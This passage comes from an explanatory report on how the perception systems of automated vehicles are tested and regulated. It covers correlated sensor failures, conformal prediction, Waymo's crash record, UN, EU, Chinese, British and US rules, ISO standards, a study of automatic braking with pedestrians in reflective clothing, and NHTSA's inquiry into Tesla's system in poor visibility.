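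The sensors don't even need a common fault. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses 0.9% of pedestrians, and that each misses 0.001% the rest of the time. Averaged over all encounters, each sensor still misses about one in 10,000. Even if the misses in fog are independent of each other, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in

0.01 × 0.009² ≈ 0.8 in a million

encounters, about 80 times as often as the simple product predicts. Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal this, because each one has exactly the error rate that its makers claim.

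Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection about weather. They argue that in fog a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar, whose light bounces off the droplets, tends to report objects that aren't there. Misses can therefore still be nearly independent across sensors, and so can false detections. This is partly right, but fog also weakens the laser light on its way to a distant pedestrian and back, so a lidar can miss the pedestrian too.

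Measurements support neither full independence nor complete overlap between sensor failures. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2018) reports that fog disturbed all four lidars tested in a fog chamber. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar and radar, and describes how bad weather distorts the sensors unequally. That is encouraging, because one sensor may still work when another does not. But these studies examined signal quality and detection accuracy, while a redundancy argument requires evidence of how often two sensors miss the same object at the same moment.

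Developers can measure this by recording both sensors' results for every object. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the camera's misses are shared, they need about 300 camera misses in which the lidar detected the pedestrian every time. At one camera miss in 10,000 encounters, that takes 3 million encounters. In the example's fog it takes only about 33,000, so developers should collect the data in the weather where both sensors are most likely to fail. Showing that the sensors are independent enough for a joint miss rate of one in 100 million would still take 300 million encounters, which is the amount of testing developers hoped to avoid by using redundant sensors.

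How the vehicle combines its sensors also matters. If it brakes whenever either of two sensors reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but also brakes for false detections from either one. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree reduces false detections, but the vehicle can then miss a person when any two sensors fail together. The sensors also share all later processing, so an extra sensor would not have fixed the tracker in Uber's car.

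### Conformal prediction

Proofs over an input set take too long for many large networks, and driving takes too long for low failure rates. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a weaker guarantee from a limited number of examples. For the shuttle's estimates of pedestrian positions, it works like this:

1. Collect n encounters in which the true position is known and which nobody used for training.
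2. For each encounter, write down the largest position error.
3. Sort the errors and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the failure rate that the makers will tolerate.

With 999 encounters and α at 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres and the next encounter comes from the same source as the others, its error will be at most 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 99%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and an error in any of the first 990 places is at most 0.8 metres.

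The argument does not depend on the network's layers or weights, so it works for a network of any size. The verifier NNV includes a probabilistic method of this kind, and Kaulen and colleagues report that it scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's other methods. The scope of the guarantee depends on how the user draws the examples. If they are random images from a pixel ball, the guarantee covers random noise, and the sample will almost certainly miss a harmful pattern that makes up one in a billion of the images in the ball.

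For rare failures, the method needs nearly as many examples as driving does. With n encounters, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so the shuttle's target of one in a million requires 999,999 encounters. The 99% is an average over all the sets of examples the makers could have collected, so the true failure rate for any one set can be higher or lower than 1%. With 999 encounters, it usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%.

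A more serious problem is that conditions on the road may differ from those in the examples. Suppose 1% of the examples are in fog, where 60% of the errors exceed the 0.8-metre limit, while only 0.4% exceed it otherwise. The overall failure rate is the guaranteed 1%. If the shuttle moves to a harbour district where 10% of encounters are in fog, the failure rate rises to 6.4%, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even in the old district, the guarantee gave little protection to a pedestrian in fog, where the failure rate was 60%.

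The makers can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each condition and testing each with enough examples. The examples also need to come from many drives. At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 100 seconds of one street on one day, so they are weak evidence about the next day.

Unlike a driving record, the calculation is easy to repeat after an update. The makers can run the new version on the stored encounters and get a new limit within hours. But they must not use those encounters to improve the network, because its errors on them would then be smaller than its errors on new ones.

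### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough without human drivers for researchers to compare their injury crash rates statistically with those of human drivers. The latest results in a peer-reviewed journal appear to be those in Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared them with human drivers' police-reported crashes, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries and fewer with airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes.

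Waymo has since published its own figures covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The table shows some of the types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
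| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers depends on several adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and it excludes freeways from the benchmark. The result also depends partly on when the robotaxis drive, since human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

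The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found fewer crashes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, although their rate in Austin was 4% higher. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

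So Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also come from many software versions, and they include at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the failure-free formula and the human benchmark both count every death.

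The record gives only an upper limit on how often Waymo's perception fails in ways that injure pedestrians. Any missed detection that led to a crash that injured a pedestrian must be among the seven such crashes in the table, so these failures cannot be frequent in the places and weather where Waymo drives. The record does not show how often the system misses someone but a cautious planner, a second sensor or the pedestrian prevents the collision. A shuttle with a similar detector but a faster or less cautious planner could have many more crashes.

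Not every crash involves perception, either. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. The crash reports also lack the data needed to calculate the miss rate. Researchers would have to compare what the system reported with what was on the road, including on the millions of miles where nothing happened.

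## What do standards and regulators require?

None of the major rules for automated driving sets a failure rate like the shuttle's, one dangerous miss in a million encounters with pedestrians. Some set a distance at which the sensors must work, some describe a test, and the newest mostly require the manufacturer to argue that its vehicle is safe enough.

### A detection range in metres

UN Regulation 157 contains one of the few numerical requirements for perception. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, such as motorways, while the driver stays ready to take over. The first version, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and required the sensors to cover at least 46 metres ahead, across the car's own lane and the lane on each side. A 2022 amendment raised the top speed to 130 km/h and required a range of at least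 150 metres at that speed.

The ranges for higher speeds closely match the earlier formula for detection distance, with half a second of delay and braking at 5 m/s². At 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, the formula gives

25 × 0.5 + 25² / (2 × 5) = 75 metres

which is exactly the range that the regulation requires. The table compares three of the required ranges with the distances needed at the dry-road and wet-road braking rates from the earlier example.

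| Top speed (km/h) | Required range (m) | Needed at 6 m/s², dry (m) | Needed at 4 m/s², wet (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 31 | 43 |
| 90 | 75 | 65 | 91 |
| 130 | 150 | 127 | 181 |

A car that only just meets the minimum at 130 km/h can stop in time on the dry road, but on the wet road it would have to detect an obstacle 31 metres sooner. The regulation allows for sensors falling short of the full range in some conditions, but requires the system to compensate, for example by slowing down. With a range of 150 metres, the car would have to slow to about 118 km/h on this wet road. If heavy rain also halved the range, the limit would be about 81 km/h. The manufacturer devises this strategy and the approval authority assesses it, so the requirement in rain is open to argument rather than a fixed number.

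To check the range, a test laboratory drives the car towards a pedestrian dummy and a motorcycle target. It places each target in turn in the car's own lane and at the outer edge of the lane on either side, for six placements in total. Passing one run of each rules out, with 95% confidence, only detectors that miss more than 39% of such targets. The tests must take place in conditions that allow the system to be switched on, but the range test doesn't have to include darkness or rain.

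The range requirement also sets no limit on consecutive missed frames, position errors or false detections. Other tests in the regulation partly fill these gaps by checking what the car does. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

For the city shuttle, 46 metres would be enough, since it needs about 37 metres to stop on wet asphalt. But a rule for motorways does not need to include tests for stop signs or children stepping out from behind parked vans.

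### The UN rules of June 2026

For fully automated driving, the UN has relied less on fixed numbers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for such systems on 24 June 2026. The same rules are now part of two international agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, manufacturers can sell a vehicle approved in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement can decline to adopt the rules by notifying the forum in writing with its reasons.

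The forum expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, but this is not certain. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and UN Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Thirteen countries would have to object, which seems unlikely because every country that voted was in favour.

NHTSA's summary of the draft lists requirements for the driving task, the manufacturer's safety management, its test methods, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicle is on the road. In session reports published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also finds no single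 performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

These rules cover perception as part of the whole driving system. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle software, the system is responsible for perception as well as planning and control, and must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its ODD.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. For the shuttle, one claim might be that the detector finds pedestrians beyond the stopping distance in any rain the ODD allows. The argument would explain how the makers chose the distance and the rain limit, and the evidence might include recordings, simulations and test drives. A proof over a pixel ball could also be included, but it would support only a claim about tiny changes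 to one image.

The EU already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines performance requirements and tests with a review of the manufacturer's documents. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allows the manufacturer to justify another measure. At 25 mph, this limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate for 2025. It is four times the shuttle's target of 25 deaths per billion hours. The limit covers the whole vehicle, so engineers would still have to divide it between perception and everything else.

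On 4 August 2026, China released a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over, and level 4 vehicles, which need no driver within a set area. According to Global Times, manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. The authorities then assess the company's capabilities, review its safety case and run tests to confirm the results. The standard also includes a uniform set of test scenarios and more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules.

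### The competent driver

The UN rules require at least the safety of a "competent and careful" human driver, and China's standard requires that of a "competent and attentive" one. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The Act sets no detection distance or failure rate. The phrase "careful and competent" resembles the British test for careless driving, which compares a person's driving with that of a competent and careful driver.

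The standard of a competent and careful driver is stricter than the average human record. Even the US death rate excluding drunk-driving crashes is too lenient a benchmark, because a competent and careful driver also doesn't speed or read messages while driving. But crash records don't identify which drivers were competent and careful, so nobody can calculate the right figure from them.

The manufacturer therefore has to define the phrase precisely. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance for the UN rules. Under this guidance, manufacturers would explain how they define the phrase and account for national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal mentions two approaches. One compares the vehicle with a model of a reference driver, and the other starts from the behaviour expected of the vehicle.

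Regulation 157 shows how a reference driver works. In its guidance, a model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If we apply these figures to a danger ahead of the shuttle at 25 mph, and ignore the time the brakes take to build up force, the driver needs

11.2 × 1.15 + 11.2² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 21 metres

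to stop. The shuttle reacts sooner but brakes much more gently, so it needs about 26 metres. To match this driver, its perception system must recognise the danger 5 metres earlier, or its planner must brake harder.

The model driver starts to react only once the other car is visible, so the model doesn't establish what a competent driver would see in fog or at dusk. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could measure this, but they would need moving scenes and distant objects. A careful driver also slows down when visibility is poor. A vehicle that keeps its speed and misses a pedestrian in fog should therefore fail the comparison, even if a human driver at the same speed would have missed the pedestrian.

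### Technical standards for the safety case

Manufacturers can use technical standards to build the argument that regulators ask for. The table shows how four of them would address different reasons the shuttle misses a stop sign.

| Reason for the miss | Standard | What it asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A chip in the camera fails | ISO 26262 | Find dangerous malfunctions and control them |
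| Everything works, but low sun hides the sign | ISO 21448 | Find conditions that trigger hazards, and reduce the risk |
| The training data has too few signs at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 | Set requirements for the network and its data |
| Nobody thought of temporary signs at roadworks | UL 4600 | Check the safety case against lists of possible omissions |

ISO 26262 ranks hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. For the highest rank, it sets a target of fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. This happens to equal the perception share of the shuttle's target for deaths, but it covers only random hardware failures. A network that missed every pedestrian at dusk while its hardware worked perfectly would not raise this failure rate.

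ISO 21448, the 2022 successor to the specification that Hoss and colleagues described, covers such cases. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a condition that starts a hazardous reaction. Low sun behind a stop sign is a triggering condition if it makes the detector miss the sign and the shuttle drive on. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. To decide when to stop, they set an acceptance criterion and derive a testing target from it, such as a number of hours driven without a hazardous error. The standard gives methods for choosing that number but does not set it.

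ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the network from those of the vehicle, specify what the training and test data must contain, and argue that the evidence supports their claims. This addresses part of the problem that Salay and Czarnecki found with ISO 26262, because developers can write requirements for the data even if they can't define a pedestrian in pixels. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy, so developers still have to justify how many dusk images are enough.

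UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists hazards and possible gaps for developers to address or justify excluding, and it requires an independent assessment. Checking a safety case against this list can reveal that it ignores roadworks, but UL 4600 too leaves the developer to decide whether a detector that misses one temporary sign in 10,000 is good enough.

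### When simulated tests count

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from simulation, and the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test methods are credible. In November 2026, Kevin Borras reported on a new international standard for this purpose, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard qualifies a virtual test environment based on how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. It can support an application under UN Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

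For the shuttle, the three parts could work like this:

- Performance: the makers compare the detector's errors in simulated and real fog at the same visibility.
- Development: they record how they built and checked the fog model, and repeat the checks when they change it.
- Use: they rely on the simulator only for the conditions they have checked. Good results for fog wouldn't qualify it for low sun.

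The performance check should measure how the simulated images affect the perception system, as well as how similar they look to real ones. Ghalan and colleagues rejected their fog formula because of its effect on steering, although its pixel values matched fairly well. In tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the car handled simulated raindrops but not real ones. A manufacturer with such results shouldn't count the simulated runs as evidence of how its car performs in rain.

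How close the simulation must be to reality depends on the claim. A crude simulator can help the makers find failures, because they can check each one on a track. But if they want to claim that failures are rare, even a small error in the simulator matters. Suppose the detector misses no pedestrians in a million simulated encounters, but the simulator makes one pedestrian in 1,000 easier to see than in reality. The detector might miss all of those pedestrians on the road, a rate a thousand times the shuttle's limit.

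ISO 26262 has a related requirement for software tools. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, every part of the toolchain used to check safety-critical decisions needs qualification. Developers have to specify what they use each tool for and show that it does this correctly. Verifiers are software too, and SoundnessBench exposed false proofs, so a manufacturer that uses a verifier's results in its safety case should examine the verifier in the same way.

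### The American plan for fixed tests

US law makes it harder to rely on a safety case. NHTSA's *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026) explains that safety standards must be objective and practicable, with specific, repeatable test procedures. Manufacturers also certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves them before sale. Requiring a safety case would therefore mean little in the US unless someone had to review it.

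In his *SAE ATS Keynote*, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, called the UN framework a starting point but "not nearly robust enough for US regulations". Six months earlier, the US representative at the UN drafting session had said her country was proud of the work. The two statements are compatible because a framework can help other countries without meeting US legal requirements.

NHTSA plans to define "behavioural competencies", things an automated vehicle must be able to do, with a test and performance measures for each. OMB, the White House budget office, lists the plan at the early "pre-rule" stage, with a first request for public comment scheduled for October 2026.

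To speed up the work, NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). SAE announced the partnership on 30 July 2026 (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026). Morrison wants the group to develop competency standards within its first year. The government must then turn them into law, which it hopes to do before the president's term ends in January 2029.

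Nobody yet knows how strict the perception tests will be. A competency such as "stops for a pedestrian" could be tested only with one dummy in daylight at 20 mph, or the tests could also cover darkness, rain and a person half hidden by a van.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

A fixed test is attractive mainly because the developer can't choose an easier one. Every manufacturer faces the same conditions, and a regulator or a rival can repeat the test. Morrison argues from the manufacturer's side in Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that a company should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A company that relies on a safety case can't be certain, because two reviewers may judge the same argument differently.

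Opponents reply that developers can design a vehicle to pass a known test without making it safe elsewhere. Volkswagen did this deliberately with its diesel cars, using software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A perception system can develop a similar fault without any intent to cheat. If developers retrain the network whenever it misses the official dummy, it will probably get better at detecting that dummy, but it may still miss a person in a wheelchair.

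Regulators can make this harder by specifying ranges and letting testers choose any value within them, as the US rule on automatic braking does for speed. For the shuttle's stop sign, testers could draw 20 of the 432 combinations of conditions at random, so the developer would know all the possible combinations but not which ones would be tested.

But this doesn't help with conditions that the regulator leaves out. Repeatable tests are easiest to run on a dry track in steady light, while low sun through drifting spray is hard to reproduce. Requiring repeatability can therefore make a specification lenient, just as requiring an easy proof can. Good simulation would help, if regulators accept its results.

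Supporters of safety cases emphasize that vehicles differ and that a safety case can use the right detection distance for each one. It also has to cover the whole ODD, including hazards that exist only in one district. It can change when the vehicle or its surroundings change, whereas a new regulation takes years. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who co-led the work on the simulation standard, welcomes the UN rules partly because they don't depend on a particular technology or use.

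The drawback is that the developer writes the specification it must meet. It can leave fog out of the ODD, count a pedestrian as detected if the system finds her in one frame out of five, or average its failures with results from easy conditions. Reviewers may not notice, especially if the document runs to thousands of pages and the company holds all the data. The truckers' association OOIDA expressed similar distrust in a March 2026 letter, quoted by Land Line, that asked for "rigorous oversight" instead of "unverified assurances from industry".

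Mutual recognition makes this problem worse. If one authority under the 1958 agreement accepts a weak argument, the manufacturer can sell the vehicle in the other countries too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 that explains the requirements with examples but adds no new obligations. A later version, dated 13 November, aims to make authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Guidance without new obligations gives lenient reviewers no new reason to refuse approval, although it can help careful ones.

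Supporters can also point to independent assessors and to monitoring on the road, which the UN rules require. Monitoring can expose a false claim that reviewers missed, and it will be particularly useful for conditions that nobody foresaw. But it reveals a problem only after a vehicle has met it in traffic. Stillman reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Developers and regulators could have foreseen both situations, and a fixed test or a good safety case should include them.

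Industry helps write the specification under both approaches. The main drafters of China's fixed scenarios and requirements include 18 vehicle manufacturers, among them BYD and Volkswagen, and the US consortium will bring industry and government experts together. Developers need to take part because they know how the systems fail. The advantage of a common standard is that competitors and the public can read it, whereas much of a safety case may remain confidential.

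China's combination is the most promising of these approaches, at least on paper. Fixed scenarios can set a minimum that no argument can lower, and the safety case can cover the many conditions those scenarios omit. The combination will work only if the safety case states its perception requirements precisely enough to test. For the shuttle, it should state that the detector finds pedestrians from 37 metres in rainfall up to a specified rate, with no detection gap longer than a specified number of frames. The authority could then test this by moving a pedestrian dummy into the road on a night when rainfall is near the specified limit.

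## What happens when a test leaves out real road conditions?

Pedestrian automatic braking is a good example of what a fixed test can miss, because its test rules are public and researchers have measured some of the gaps. These systems assist a human driver and brake only when a crash is imminent. Their crash figures don't apply directly to a driverless shuttle, which has no driver to brake first and often has more sensors. But both kinds of vehicle have to detect people in camera images, and clothing that causes one network to miss a pedestrian may cause another to miss them too.

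### The US rule on automatic braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 will require automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA published the rule in May 2024, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

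- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

In the test scenarios, the car has to avoid the collision completely. A car that slows from 40 mph to 5 mph and then touches the dummy fails.

At higher speeds the rule is more lenient, because it requires the car only to brake, not to avoid a collision. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking of the earlier examples, a car at 62 mph must detect a stopped vehicle from 78 metres away to avoid hitting it, and a car at 90 mph must detect it from 155 metres. If the car at 90 mph first detects the vehicle at 60 metres, it still brakes automatically but hits the vehicle at about 75 mph.

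According to NIST, the rule relies on an international standard, ISO 19206-2:2018, for the pedestrian dummy. A common dummy lets different laboratories repeat the same test, but it also limits how much the test pedestrians can vary.

NHTSA has amended the rule once, in November 2024, when it partly granted requests for changes and corrected an error in the scenario where an obstruction hides a crossing pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. Harris and colleagues report that the court put the case on hold the next month and that it was still on hold in April 2026.

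On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the public still has 60 days to comment and the old deadlines apply until NHTSA adopts new ones.

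NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* quotes the agency's concern that the current timeline could leave manufacturers unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

A later deadline is better than an easier test, because cars that fail in the dark will still count as failing. But NHTSA is also asking whether the core requirements are practicable and whether unexpected braking creates a danger, so the requirements may change. The concern about braking is reasonable. Land Line reports that truck drivers told regulators about automatic braking set off by the shadow of an overpass, and a specification that ignores false detections would allow this.

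### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Reflective clothing makes people easier for drivers to see at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether it also helps automatic braking. They used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h, almost exactly the shuttle's top speed, towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk, which it would hit unless it braked.

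The dummy crossed from the near side or the far side in one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, three centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The researchers also set the street lighting at the crosswalk to off, 10 lux, or 20 lux, the level that US road authorities recommend. With low-beam headlights, this gave 24 combinations per car, and the researchers ran each car up to three times in each. Two more combinations paired black clothing with high beams and no street lighting.

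The Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its 53 runs, the CR-V in 84% of 55 and the CX-5 in 88% of 59. The CR-V never slowed for the jacket or the strips at any light level. The CX-5 slowed for the jacket but not for the strips. The table shows how much of its speed the CX-5 lost on average before reaching the dummy, with low beams on.

| Dummy's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
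| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |

A 30% reduction still means an impact at 28 km/h. The jacket helped on the dark road, but under good street lighting the car slowed more for plain black clothing. So engineers can't assume that a result at one light level applies at others.

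The result for the strips is the most worrying because strips on moving wrists, knees and ankles help a human driver recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have registered separate bright pieces rather than a complete human shape. The Forester failed once with the strips and otherwise always stopped, so a 2023 car could handle nearly all of these conditions.

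The usual tests had not revealed the problem because their dummies don't wear reflective clothing. In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). Dummies must meet strict requirements meant to make them look human to every sensor. Kidd and Spivey warn that these requirements may encourage manufacturers to build software that works too narrowly, and recommend that test organisations vary the clothing.

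Road workers and emergency crews wear reflective strips because they work close to traffic. If a car reacts to these clothes as the CR-V and CX-5 did, its automatic braking gives the least help to the people most exposed to traffic. Their strips are usually on bright fluorescent material, but the study tested them only on black. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the brighter background would make the human shape recognizable again. They also tested only one car of each model, with few runs per combination, so the percentages are not real-world crash rates.

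The tests have since changed, but mainly in how they treat darkness. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* explains that IIHS rated cars separately for day and night before 2024, and that its ratings now emphasise performance at night. NHTSA (2025) postponed planned changes to the driver-assistance part of its consumer ratings until the 2027 model year. Its announcement of the proposed amendments to FMVSS 127 covers speed tolerances and tests of whether the system detects its own malfunctions, but does not mention clothing.

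A hazard checklist like the one Hu and colleagues used could have led to this condition without a crash or a special study, because applying the guide word "more" to the light a pedestrian reflects leads to the case of a person in reflective clothing. The shuttle's makers should also test with the clothes that people in the district wear, including those of street repair workers.

### When a car doesn't notice that it can't see

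An operating domain that excludes fog or strong glare is safe only if the vehicle recognises these conditions and responds in time. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD) can do this. FSD steers and brakes on city streets and highways, but it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, including that fatal one. Its findings are in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

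Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or it warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

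The timing of the warning matters as much as whether it comes. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver touches the brake, yet the alert still satisfies a specification that requires only "an alert when visibility is poor".

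The average rate at which the software detects poor visibility can also be misleading, because the software may miss the strongest glare, in which the cameras also miss the car ahead. A better measure is how often the system warns the driver in time when it has failed to detect an object. Making the software more sensitive would help, but it would also produce more false warnings, which drivers learn to ignore.

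Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" removes the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made it difficult to find every similar crash.

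The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect inquiry, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and asked for answers by 12 August. The inquiry was still under way in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported on a later crash. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective.

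Several of the questions resemble the outline of a specification. NHTSA wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately it measures their speed. For conditions that vary in severity, Tesla must state the physical limits, such as the visibility range or the density of the fog. It must also give the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, and the driver receiving a warning, and list any conditions the system cannot recognise.

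The agency's definition of reduced visibility may be too narrow. It covers only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of what wipers and headlights may clear. Yet the CR-V in the IIHS study did not slow for the dummy on an unlit road with its low beams on. An inquiry that uses this definition could miss a system that does not register how little it detects at night.

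Tesla sets no such limits in its public statements. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. If Tesla defined the operating domain by this claim, the input set would have to include the thickest fog and the strongest glare on any road where the system is available.

The shuttle has nobody at the wheel to warn, so it would have to slow down or pull over by itself.

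### What failed in Waymo's cars

Tests that leave out real conditions miss failures of planning as well as perception. Waymo's recall filings for its robotaxis describe both kinds of failure, and sometimes don't make clear which one caused an event.

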